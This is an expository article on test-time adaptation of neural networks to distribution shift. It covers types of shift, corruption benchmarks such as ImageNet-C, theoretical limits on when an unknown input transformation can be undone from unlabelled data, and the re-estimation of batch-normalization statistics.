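# Test-time adaptation of neural networks to distribution shift, and which transformations are recoverable

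## Distribution shift and adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained neural network or its inputs during deployment so that the network can handle data unlike its training data. It has access only to the new inputs, not their labels. Some methods update the network's weights, some replace statistics stored inside it, and some alter only the inputs. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) dates the start of research under this name to around 2020. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, but some now covers speech, video, robotics and language models.

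A standard example of the problem is ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Its top guess is wrong on 23.9% of clean test photographs (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*) and on 82.0% of test photographs with strong artificial fog, noise, blur and similar damage (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*). Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people cope with snow, blur and pixelation rather well.

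The share of lost accuracy that a method can recover depends on what the distribution shift leaves unchanged. For example, a foggy street has roughly as many cars as a clear one, and neighbouring pixels in a foggy photograph still resemble each other. An invariant is a property that the shift preserves and that a method can use as evidence. Much of the difference between adaptation methods is in which invariant they use.

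### Which part of the data has shifted

The source distribution, $p_{\text{source}}(x,y)$, is the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in the training data. The target distribution, $p_{\text{target}}(x,y)$, is the joint distribution in the data the network receives after deployment. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. A joint distribution can be factored as the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, times the probability of each label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$, or as the frequency of each class, $p(y)$, times the distribution of inputs within that class, $p(x\mid y)$. Researchers usually classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

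In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a driving system trained in clear weather and deployed in fog or snow, where the same classes look different.

In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses seasonal disease as an example. Scans of infected lungs look much the same all year, but a clinic gets many more of them in some months.

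In a concept shift, $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y\mid x)$ changes. This happens when a new team of annotators follows a different convention, so the same picture has a different correct label.

(There is also conditional shift, in which the classes keep their frequencies and change their appearance, as when "car" meant mostly sedans in training and mostly trucks afterwards.)

These distinctions matter because unlabelled test inputs provide information only about $p_{\text{target}}(x)$. A pure concept shift leaves that distribution unchanged, so a deployed system could not detect it from inputs alone, however many it collected. Most test-time adaptation research therefore deals with covariate shift, where the input distribution changes, and a smaller part deals with label shift, where a change in class proportions also changes the input distribution.

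### The transformed-input picture

We can model the shift more specifically as a transformation $T$ that a system might be able to undo. An ordinary input $x$ has label $y$, but the network receives $T(x)$, and the correct answer is still $y$. The transformation might be fog, a camera mounted upside down, a sensor with its wires crossed, or a cipher applied to text.

Hendrycks and Dietterich use the same picture in their definition of corruption robustness. For a classifier $f$, a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, it is

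$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big],$$

the share of inputs that $f$ still labels correctly after the damage, averaged over kinds of damage. The $y$ in this formula belongs to the undamaged $x$. The rule may also contain some randomness: their artificial fog has a different cloud for every image.

Researchers usually classify such transformations as covariate shift, which is slightly wrong because covariate shift assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. If handwritten digits are turned upside down, a 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. An input of that shape had the label 9 in the source data, so $p(y\mid x)$ has changed for that $x$. Calling fog covariate shift does little harm, since heavily fogged images hardly occur in the training data and so have no earlier labels to conflict with. The distinction matters more for rotations, crossed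 wires and ciphers, because $T(x)$ can match a source input that had a different label.

### What the system has and what it lacks

The adapting system always has the trained network and the unlabelled test inputs it receives in deployment. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, arrange methods along a spectrum according to what else they use. Source-free methods keep only the network from training. Source-light methods also use a little source information, such as the network's average internal activations on training data or a set of unlabelled training examples. At the far end, some methods keep the labelled training set, which requires storage and is often impossible for privacy reasons or because a third party built the model.

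Two things are missing: the test labels and any description of $T$. In a long deployment the system usually gets no notice of when $T$ changes, either. Without labels it cannot compute its own error, so it has no direct way of checking whether an update helped. Methods that learn during deployment get around this with a proxy loss, a quantity they can compute without labels and minimize in place of the true error (the uncertainty of the network's own predictions is a common choice). With weights $\theta$, step size $\alpha$ and proxy loss $\mathcal{L}$, the update on test data $x_t$ is

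$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t;\theta_t).$$

This rule does not use the label $y$, so lowering $\mathcal{L}$ may or may not lower the error, depending on how well the two align for the given shift. Niu and colleagues conclude that existing theory offers no universal guarantee, only results for particular objectives, update rules and kinds of test data.

### One input, a batch or a stream

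Adaptation settings differ in how much evidence goes into an update and in how long the update lasts.

A system can adapt to each input separately, which lets it handle inputs that have undergone different transformations, but a single image gives little evidence about a distribution. A batch gives much better estimates of quantities such as average brightness, provided its images share the same shift and contain a fair mix of classes. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that when many images of one class arrive in a row, even a large batch mostly reflects that class rather than the shift.

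In a stream, inputs arrive in order, the system answers as it goes, and what it learned from earlier inputs can help with later ones. Video is the obvious example, but its successive frames are correlated, so the batch problem comes back. Authors disagree about whether test-time adaptation includes the offline setting, in which the system has the whole test set and can pass over it many times before answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* includes it, while Xiao and Snoek treat it as a neighbouring problem.

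How long an update lasts is a separate choice. An episodic system restores its original weights after each episode, while a continual one keeps its changes. Published results are awkward to compare because the length of an episode varies. An episode is a single input in some work and all 50,000 images with one type of corruption in Hwang and colleagues' experiments.

Whether a network is reset between corruptions has a large effect on its accuracy. Hwang and colleagues ran existing methods on a ResNet-50 that adapted one image at a time through fifteen corruptions. EATA, which updates only on inputs with fairly certain predictions, averaged 38.2% accuracy when they reset the network between corruptions and 27.3% when they did not. Without a reset, the network can reuse what it has learned, but it also carries its mistakes forward.

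*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses a common division of test conditions into "mild" and "wild" scenarios. In the mild scenario, each batch has a single type of shift and shuffled classes. In the wild scenarios, inputs arrive one at a time, several shifts are mixed together, or the class balance drifts over time. A method that works only in the mild scenario needs data arranged in a way that real deployments rarely provide.

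### Robustness prepared in advance

The main alternative is domain generalization, which trains a network on varied or deliberately altered data and then freezes it, so that it does not need adapting at test time. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 whose training set included artistically restyled ImageNet pictures, its error score on corrupted images was about a tenth lower. The gains do not always extend to new corruptions, though. Earlier work that they cite found that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs.

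A frozen network also has to handle every transformation with the same weights, so it cannot classify the same shape as a 9 when the camera is upright and as a 6 when the camera is upside down. An adapting system may be able to, because a batch of upside-down digits also contains 4s and 7s, which show that the images are rotated.

A frozen network has the advantage of behaving after deployment as it did when its developers tested it, whereas an adapting network may get worse during use. Domain adaptation is an intermediate approach that trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, so it needs the target data before deployment. These approaches can be combined. For example, one of the networks that Hwang and colleagues adapt had already been trained with AugMix, a method that mixes altered copies of images into training.

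### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence about image classifiers comes from two datasets by Hendrycks and Dietterich. ImageNet-C consists of artificially corrupted ImageNet validation photographs, and CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Both use fifteen types of corruption at five severities, which makes 75 versions of each test set.

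| Group | Corruptions | Causes they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discreteness of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Poor lighting, enlarging a small image, lossy compression |

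The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions, since the evaluation would then measure memory for particular kinds of damage. The benchmark provides four extra types for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

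$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean over the fifteen corruptions is the mCE. ResNet-50 scores 66% on fog, 80% on Gaussian noise and 76.7% overall. These are ratios to AlexNet and should not be read as error rates.

A second version of the score first subtracts each network's clean error, so it measures how much corruption raises the error. ResNet-50 scores 105% on this version. Its clean error is far lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), but corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

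Adaptation papers often omit the scaling and report the plain error or accuracy at severity 5 only, averaged over the fifteen corruptions. These protocols also differ in the number of images used. Hwang and colleagues use 50,000 ImageNet images per corruption, whereas the common continual protocol that Maharana and colleagues describe uses 5,000.

ImageNet-C has also become a weaker test of distribution shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large collection of web images and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise, blur, weather and compression. For a network trained on such a collection, a blurred photograph is hardly a distribution shift, and a good score may only mean that the training data contained plenty of blur. The paper's replacement benchmark has six deliberately strange distortions, one of which rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures.

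The old benchmark is still not easy at full severity. The best adaptation method in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages 50.44% accuracy with a large version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web.

### Three conditions for recovery

A transformation is recoverable if a system can restore the network's performance using only unlabelled transformed inputs and whatever it kept from training.

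Adaptation can work only if the transformation $T$ preserves the information about the label. If $T$ turns every image black, no method can do better than guessing the most common class.

Adapting to a transformation without labels is possible only if the data determine how to undo it. Suppose a sensor sends one of two signals, each half of the time and in random order, and someone crosses the wires so that the signals are swapped. No information is lost, but the stream is still half one signal and half the other, so no amount of it will reveal the swap. Such a rearrangement is called a distribution-preserving map. A single anchor, meaning a known pair of an original input and its transformed version, would be enough to reveal the swap.

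Finally, the algorithm has to find the right correction, and an update that lowers the proxy loss can move the network away from it. Hwang and colleagues ran Tent, which adjusts a network to make its predictions more certain, 100 times on ImageNet-C fog, one image at a time. It collapsed in every run, averaging 1.5% accuracy. Their own method reached 59.0% starting from the same network, so the fog alone does not explain the collapse. ReCAP, a later method that also pushes towards certainty, averaged 39.2%, but its accuracy fell below 5% in 33 of 100 runs. The runs used the same images in different orders.

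## When an unknown transformation can be undone in principle

Two of the three conditions for recovery do not depend on the algorithm: the transformation must preserve the information about the label, and the data must determine how to undo it.

### What a transformation can destroy

The lowest error that any classifier can reach on a distribution is its Bayes error. A classifier that receives $z = T(x)$ reaches it by choosing the most probable label for each $z$, so the Bayes error is

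$$1-\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\max_y p(y\mid z)\big].$$

If $T$ is invertible, every $z$ comes from exactly one original $x$ and has the same label probabilities as that $x$. The Bayes error is therefore the same before and after the transformation. An upside-down camera, a fixed shuffling of the pixels and a substitution cipher are all invertible, however scrambled the result looks.

If $T$ sends two inputs $a$ and $b$ to the same output, a classifier has to give both the same label. The Bayes error rises by

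$$\max_y p(a,y)+\max_y p(b,y)-\max_y\big[p(a,y)+p(b,y)\big],$$

which is zero if $a$ and $b$ have the same most probable label and positive if they do not. Suppose half of the tomatoes on a conveyor belt are red and ripe, the other half are green and unripe, and the camera loses its colour so that both come out the same grey. The Bayes error goes from 0 to 50%, and no later processing can bring it back down. Cropping away the background also merges inputs, but it does no harm if the background has no bearing on the label. Noise has a weaker version of the same effect, since a noisy image could have come from several originals and some of those may belong to different classes.

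Information can also be lost inside the network. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) studies methods that train a network until its internal features have the same distribution on source and target data. This training may discard features that the target labels depend on, and the resulting error can't be measured without target labels.

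### Transformations that leave the same evidence

If an invertible transformation $T$ is known, applying $T^{-1}$ undoes it. An adapting system has to infer $T$ from the data. If a non-trivial map preserves the source distribution, applying that map before $T$ produces the same shifted distribution as $T$ alone, so the system can't identify $T$ from that distribution alone.

Let $X$ be a random source input. An invertible map $m$ is distribution-preserving if $m(X)$ has the same distribution as $X$. Suppose one deployment applies the transformation $T$ and another applies $T\circ m$, meaning $m$ followed by $T$. Since $m(X)$ and $X$ have the same distribution, so do the unlabelled inputs $T(m(X))$ and $T(X)$ that the two deployments produce. Any algorithm that uses only these inputs will therefore respond to both deployments in the same way.

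The correct answers may still differ. If $h(x)$ is the label of an original input $x$, then the correct label for a received input $z$ is

$$h\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)\ \text{ under } T,\qquad h\big(m^{-1}(T^{-1}(z))\big)\ \text{ under } T\circ m.$$

These agree for every $z$ only if $m$ keeps each input within its class. A map that swaps slanted 4s with upright 4s is harmless, but one that swaps 2s with 9s is not. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in networks that translate handwritten digits into printed ones. The output can have exactly the right distribution of printed digits even when a handwritten 2 comes out as a printed 9.

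When $T$ is invertible, distribution-preserving maps are also the only cause of ambiguity. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022), in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, call a map from target inputs back to source inputs admissible if it makes the two input distributions match. Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ are both admissible. Then $S = R_2R_1^{-1}$ takes the source distribution to the target distribution and back, so it preserves the source distribution, and $R_2 = SR_1$. They prove this for linear maps, and the same argument works for any invertible maps.

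Recovery therefore requires all the admissible maps under consideration to imply the same labels, but it does not require the system to identify $T$ exactly.

### A flip with two classes

Suppose each input is a single number, class A is at $-1$ and class B is at $+1$, and a trained network outputs B whenever the number is positive. The unknown transformation either leaves the input unchanged or flips its sign, $x\mapsto -x$. Both are invertible, so the Bayes error is zero in either case.

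If the classes are equally common, this is the same as the sensor with crossed wires. The flip swaps the classes but leaves the distribution unchanged, so the network is either always right or always wrong, and we cannot tell which from unlabelled data.

Suppose class B makes up 70% of the source data. A flip then moves the majority from $+1$ to $-1$, which is easy to detect. A system that checks which side has the majority in 25 test inputs will be wrong about 1.7% of the time. With a majority of only 51%, the same reliability takes about 11,000 inputs, so a nearly symmetric distribution can be almost as troublesome as an exactly symmetric one.

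This check assumes that the class frequencies have stayed the same. A label shift could also have moved the majority.

| What happened | Share at −1 | Share at +1 | Correct label at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 70% | A |
| Flip | 70% | 30% | B |
| Class frequencies swapped | 70% | 30% | A |

The last two rows have the same unlabelled data but opposite correct labels. If the classes had different shapes, the unlabelled data would differ between the two rows. For example, if class B were spread between 0.5 and 1.5 while class A stayed exactly at $-1$, a flip would put the spread-out cluster on the negative side, which no change in class frequencies could do.

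Without such a difference, only prior knowledge can favour one explanation. If class frequencies swap in one deployment out of ten and crossed wires occur in one out of a thousand, the label shift is a hundred times as likely as the flip. Collecting more inputs does not change those odds. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, call this help from prior knowledge "soft" identifiability. In their example, the input is a Gaussian label plus Gaussian noise, so unlabelled data determine only the sum of their variances. Prior beliefs about each variance still narrow how that sum divides between them, especially when the sum is small.

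### Unknown matrices

If a system can rule out most transformations beforehand, fewer explanations fit the same data. Suppose $z = Ax$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible $d\times d$ matrix and the inputs have mean zero. If $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the source and target covariance matrices, then $\Sigma_t = A\Sigma_sA^{\top}$, and the matrices that satisfy this equation are

$$A=\Sigma_t^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2},\qquad Q^{\top}Q=I.$$

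Here $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. In 32 dimensions, $A$ has 1,024 unknown entries and the covariances give 528 equations, which leaves 496 degrees of freedom. In one dimension, $Q$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, which is the flip again.

Any method that aligns only means and covariances has this ambiguity unless something else determines $Q$. For instance, *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations* (2022) projects each domain onto the eigenvectors of its own covariance matrix. An eigenvector multiplied by $-1$ is still an eigenvector, so the sign of each axis is arbitrary.

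For Gaussian data, statistics beyond the mean and covariance cannot help, because those two determine the distribution completely. A round Gaussian cloud, for example, looks the same after any rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes this as an old problem in multivariate statistics and explains that non-Gaussian variables solve it.

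Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to undo an unknown linear transformation by looking for a change of coordinates that makes the components statistically independent. Take two independent variables that are each uniform between $-1$ and $1$, so that the data fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° produces a diamond, whose horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other (a point at the far right must be near the middle vertically). ICA can detect this dependence and rotate the diamond back into a square. It cannot determine which of the eight rotations and reflections that map the square to itself would restore the original coordinates, so the axes may end up swapped and either sign may be flipped.

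In $d$ dimensions, independent non-Gaussian components reduce the ambiguity to $2^d\,d!$ combinations of permutations and signs, or about 3.7 billion for ten components. Knowing the source data can reduce it further. Classical ICA has no access to the original components, but an adapting system may have stored a description of each one's distribution. If every component's distribution is asymmetric and no two have the same shape, even after mirroring, then every permutation or sign change alters the distribution of the data, and $A$ is fully determined.

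Real data rarely have independent components, so Gulrajani and Hashimoto derive conditions from third moments, which are averages of products of three coordinates and measure how lopsided the data are. They also test a dataset directly by applying a random rotation or reflection to one part of it, running an algorithm to align that part with an untouched part, and checking whether the algorithm returns the same rotation or reflection. If the data had a symmetry, the algorithm would sometimes return a different answer.

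They ran this test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. With a million artificially varied digits, they could certify at 95% confidence that any two admissible linear maps send a digit to points at most 0.16 apart, for digits scaled to length 1. The median distance from a digit to the nearest one of a different class was 0.51, so the remaining uncertainty would rarely change a label. With only the 70,000 original images, the bound was 0.56, which is larger than that median distance. The result suggests that a system could undo an unknown matrix using MNIST digits alone, provided that the test digits have the same distribution as the training digits before the matrix is applied.

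### Unrestricted nonlinear transformations

Independence is no longer enough to undo $T$ when $T$ can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the data can then always be split into independent components in infinitely many ways. Their 1999 journal paper on the same problem is usually cited for this result.

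*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the core of the argument. For any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, there is a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. One choice is

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{P}\big(X_2\le x_2 \mid X_1=x_1\big),$$

the rank of $x_2$ among inputs with the same $x_1$. For continuous data, this rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so it is independent of $x_1$. We could therefore take any observed variable, however mixed, to be one of the original components. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps either, because a nonlinear function can give a single variable any continuous distribution we like.

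Ranks also provide a way to construct maps that preserve the data's distribution. Each map uses ranks to convert the data into independent uniform variables, converts those into a round Gaussian cloud, rotates the cloud, and then reverses the conversions. The data keep their original distribution, but nearly every individual input moves. Because the rotation can be by any angle, there are infinitely many such maps in two or more dimensions.

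Far fewer maps preserve a distribution in one dimension than in higher dimensions. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a continuous distribution on a line has at most one such smooth map besides the identity. Converting the data to ranks makes the distribution uniform, so the map must then have slope $+1$ or $-1$ everywhere, because stretching any part would lower the density there. The only such map besides the identity is $u\mapsto 1-u$, which swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th, for example.

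The size of the family matters in experiments too. Shrestha and colleagues gave several image-translation networks ordinary MNIST digits and, separately, digits rotated by 90°. The networks that only matched distributions often changed a digit's identity. The rotation is linear because it only rearranges pixels, and the MNIST certificate suggests that few linear maps would fit. However, these networks could also learn a vast number of nonlinear maps.

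Gulrajani and Hashimoto saw a similar effect when they varied the network architecture. Maps that matched the distributions but got the labels wrong were a serious problem with fully connected networks and were nearly absent with convolutional networks, whose features depend on small patches of the image.

Extra evidence can reduce the ambiguity without that restriction. Some nonlinear methods use the order of inputs in a time series, and others use another observed variable that changes the distributions of the hidden components.

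### Impossibility theorems for adaptation without labels

Learning theory has a more general version of this problem, in which the target labels need not come from a transformation. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions guarantee that a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data will find a classifier with low target error.

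The positive result they start from is a bound on the target error $R_t(h)$ of a classifier $h$:

$$R_t(h)\le R_s(h)+d+\lambda.$$

$R_s(h)$ is the source error. The distance $d$ measures how well the classifiers under consideration can distinguish the two input distributions, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any one of those classifiers achieves on source and target together. If $d$ and $\lambda$ are both small, training on the source data is enough. A system can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs, but $\lambda$ depends on the missing target labels.

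Many papers assume covariate shift, where each input keeps the same label probabilities. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this assumption cannot replace any of the others. In one of their examples, source inputs lie at $\xi, 3\xi, 5\xi$ and so on for a small number $\xi$, all with label 0, and target inputs lie at $0, 2\xi, 4\xi$ and so on, all with label 1. The points interleave, so simple threshold classifiers can barely distinguish the two distributions. No input occurs in both, so covariate shift holds trivially. A classifier that is perfect on the source data is still wrong on almost every target input.

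The proof uses two possible labellings that agree on all source inputs and disagree on all target inputs. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. The classifier's target error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. So for every learner and any amount of data, some labelling gives a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The result also applies to test-time adaptation methods, which usually have less information than this learner because most of them no longer have the source data.

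These worst-case results rely on labels that alternate between neighbouring points, which is unrealistic for photographs. Johansson and colleagues give an example without such fine alternation. Inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ in a square, and the label is 1 when $x_2$ is positive. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target inputs fill the other two.

In the source data, $x_2$ is positive exactly when $x_1$ is negative, so a classifier can reach zero source error using either coordinate. Each coordinate separately has the same distribution in source and target. The two classifiers are equally good by every measure available without target labels, but on the target data the $x_2$ classifier is always right and the $x_1$ classifier is always wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives another counterexample to the idea that matching features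 and low source error are enough for low target error.

The square extends the flip example to two dimensions. Reflecting the source data either left to right or top to bottom produces the target distribution. The left-right reflection keeps class 1 in the upper half, while the top-bottom reflection moves it to the lower half. Applying both reflections preserves the source distribution but swaps the classes.

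If covariate shift holds and the source data cover every region where target inputs occur, the source labels of similar inputs determine the target labels. This seldom helps with transformed inputs, which tend either to be missing from the source data or to appear there with different labels.

Adaptation may take a great deal of data even where it is possible. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, though, unlabelled target inputs provably help, because they can make up most of those examples.

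### Sparse structure and a single anchor

A few paired examples can resolve ambiguities that no amount of unpaired data could. Shrestha and colleagues prove that one paired example (an anchor) is enough to identify a nonlinear transformation that is sparse in a particular way.

The theorem assumes that $T$ is smooth, invertible and deterministic, and that unlimited unpaired inputs are available from both distributions. The sparsity condition requires that, for every input coordinate $k$, there is a group of output coordinates whose only common influence is $k$. A rotation by 90° satisfies this condition because each pixel influences exactly one output. Multiplying by a matrix with no zero entries violates it, since every input then influences every output. A more technical condition requires the derivatives of $T$ to vary enough from one input to another. The anchor must be an exact pair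 $(x, T(x))$, with $x$ drawn at random from the source distribution.

Among all invertible maps that match the target distribution and fit the anchor, the method chooses the one with the fewest nonzero derivatives, meaning the fewest influences of inputs on outputs. With probability one over the choice of the anchor, this map equals $T$, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero.

The proof shortens the list of candidates in three steps:

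1. An earlier theorem on sparse nonlinear mixing shows that a map with so few influences can differ from $T$ only by a permutation of the coordinates and a separate invertible function on each one.
2. Matching the distributions forces each of these functions to turn one known one-dimensional distribution into another. There are only two smooth ways to do that, one increasing and one decreasing. At most $2^d\,d!$ candidates remain, the same number as in linear ICA, with reversed percentiles in place of reversed signs.
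3. A wrong candidate fits the anchor only by coincidence. Reversing the percentiles of a coordinate leaves only its median in place, and a permutation requires two coordinates of the anchor to match exactly. A random anchor has probability zero of doing either.

The experiments support the theory, though some error remained even with an anchor. On artificial two-dimensional data, adding an anchor reduced the learned map's average error from 0.83 to 0.17. For MNIST and its rotated copy, the error per pixel was 0.20 with one anchor, compared with 0.35 for a method that used the class label of every digit in both sets, and 0.60 for CycleGAN, a translation network that uses no pairs.

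The method needed ten anchors to translate outline drawings into photographs of rotated shoes. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the difference from the theorem to two causes: real images are only approximately sparse, and training does not find the exact optimum. On a measure of perceptual difference, where lower is better, the method scored 0.32. A competing method that was given the type of every shoe scored 0.29, and the ten other methods scored 0.38 or worse.

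They also matched two kinds of measurement on single cells, where pairs are scarce because measuring a cell destroys it. One anchor improved the matching substantially only when they also rewarded sparsity. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires both an anchor and sparsity.

These experiments measured how well the translated data matched their targets and did not test a trained classifier in deployment. The method needs source inputs and a full training run, so it is more demanding than most test-time adaptation. The theorem does not cover noisy anchors or the number of unpaired inputs needed.

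### Recovering only what the label depends on

A classifier does not need every detail of the original input, so results on partial identifiability are useful here. They show that some properties of the data can be determined even when others cannot.

*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) models an image as a smooth invertible function of hidden variables. Some of these variables, called the content, have the same distribution in every domain, or setting in which data were collected. The distributions of the rest, called the style, vary between domains. For example, one style variable might describe the background, which could be sand in one domain and trees in another.

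Under their assumptions, data from enough domains determine each style variable up to a permutation and an invertible rescaling. The content variables are determined only as a block, so the system may learn them in an arbitrarily scrambled form. The scrambling is invertible and the same in every domain, so a classifier trained on the scrambled variables with source labels also works on the target.

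The theorem requires strong assumptions. The hidden variables must be independent within each domain, the class frequencies must stay the same, and each domain may alter a style variable only through a monotone function, one that always increases or always decreases. With $n_s$ style variables, the theorem needs $2n_s+1$ sufficiently different domains, while earlier results often needed $2n+1$, where $n$ is the total number of hidden variables. If 2 of 20 hidden variables change, that means 5 domains instead of 41. A network trained on a single dataset has fewer than 5. In *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Li, Cai and colleagues consider the requirements on the number of domains, monotone functions and class frequencies hard to satisfy in practice.

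Recovering the relevant variables only as a scrambled block is not always enough to adapt a classifier correctly. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, consider hidden variables that may be causes or effects of the label. In pictures of horses, the shape of the head might count as a cause of the label "horse", and a saddle as an effect of it. The old classifier remains correct if only the distribution of the causes changes, but it needs a correction if the class frequencies change. A scrambled block does not show which variables are causes and which are effects, so the system cannot determine whether to correct the classifier. Ng and colleagues prove that separating causes from effects resolves this, given enough sufficiently varied source domains.

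Recovery can also be partial because only some inputs have a definite label. If the flip example gains a third class at 0 and the outer two remain equally common, the flip is still undetectable. But it doesn't move inputs at 0, so a system can classify those with confidence and should be unsure about the rest.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto turn this into an error bound. If the correct map is admissible, a classifier's target error is at most the source classifier's error plus the classifier's largest disagreement with the labels implied by any admissible map. Nobody can list every map a neural network could represent, so they run an alignment method from several random starting points and take the classifier's largest disagreement with the labels implied by the resulting maps. These runs can miss a wrong map.

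One test of the approach used photographs as the source and quick drawings as the target. Ordinary alignment produced a classifier that was overconfident in most of its predictions, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.24. Training a classifier to minimize the worst disagreement reduced the gap to 0.04.

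## Re-estimating normalization statistics

The simplest adaptation methods assume that a shift only rescales and offsets each of a network's internal signals. If that holds, a system can undo the shift using only each signal's mean and variance, which it can estimate from unlabelled inputs without any training. Many image classifiers already store these statistics for their training data in batch normalization layers.

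### The adaptation step

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and the responses of one filter at every position form a channel. Batch normalization puts each channel on a standard scale. For a value $z$ in the channel, the output is

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over all images in the batch and all positions in each image. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ in training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch and keeps a running average of each. After deployment it normally uses these stored averages, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

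If the inputs become foggy, the stored averages no longer match the channel's activations, and later layers receive values outside the range of the training data. The adaptation step replaces $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ with the statistics of the test batch, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$, without changing any learned weights. Tent also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make predictions more certain.

A small batch gives poor estimates, so some methods mix the two sets of statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, treat the stored statistics as if they came from $N$ extra images. With $n$ test images, the stored statistics get the weight $w=N/(N+n)$, and the mixture is

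$$\bar\mu=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2.$$

Setting $N=0$ uses only the test batch, and a very large $N$ amounts to no adaptation.

### Which transformations it undoes

Suppose a shift turns every value $z$ in a channel into $az+b$, with $a>0$. The channel's mean becomes $a\mu_s+b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_s$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, normalizing with the new statistics gives

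$$\frac{(az+b)-(a\mu_s+b)}{a\sigma_s}=\frac{z-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

which is exactly the value before the shift. For example, take a channel with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and a shift to $0.5z+2$. A value of 14 used to normalize to 1. It now arrives as 9, which the stored statistics turn into −0.25. The new mean is 7 and the new standard deviation is 2, so re-estimation turns the 9 back into 1. If $a$ is negative, the result comes back with the wrong sign, because a mean and a variance cannot reveal a flip.

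Rotating a channel by 90° rearranges its values but does not change their mean or variance, so re-estimation has no effect. Rotating the input image also makes a filter that detects vertical edges respond to edges that were originally horizontal. Re-estimation can correct the filter's average response but cannot swap its output with another filter's.

Mixing channels causes a similar problem. If two uncorrelated channels have mean 0 and variance 1, replacing them with $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ leaves the means and variances unchanged. The new channels are also uncorrelated, so even matching full covariances would miss this mixture.

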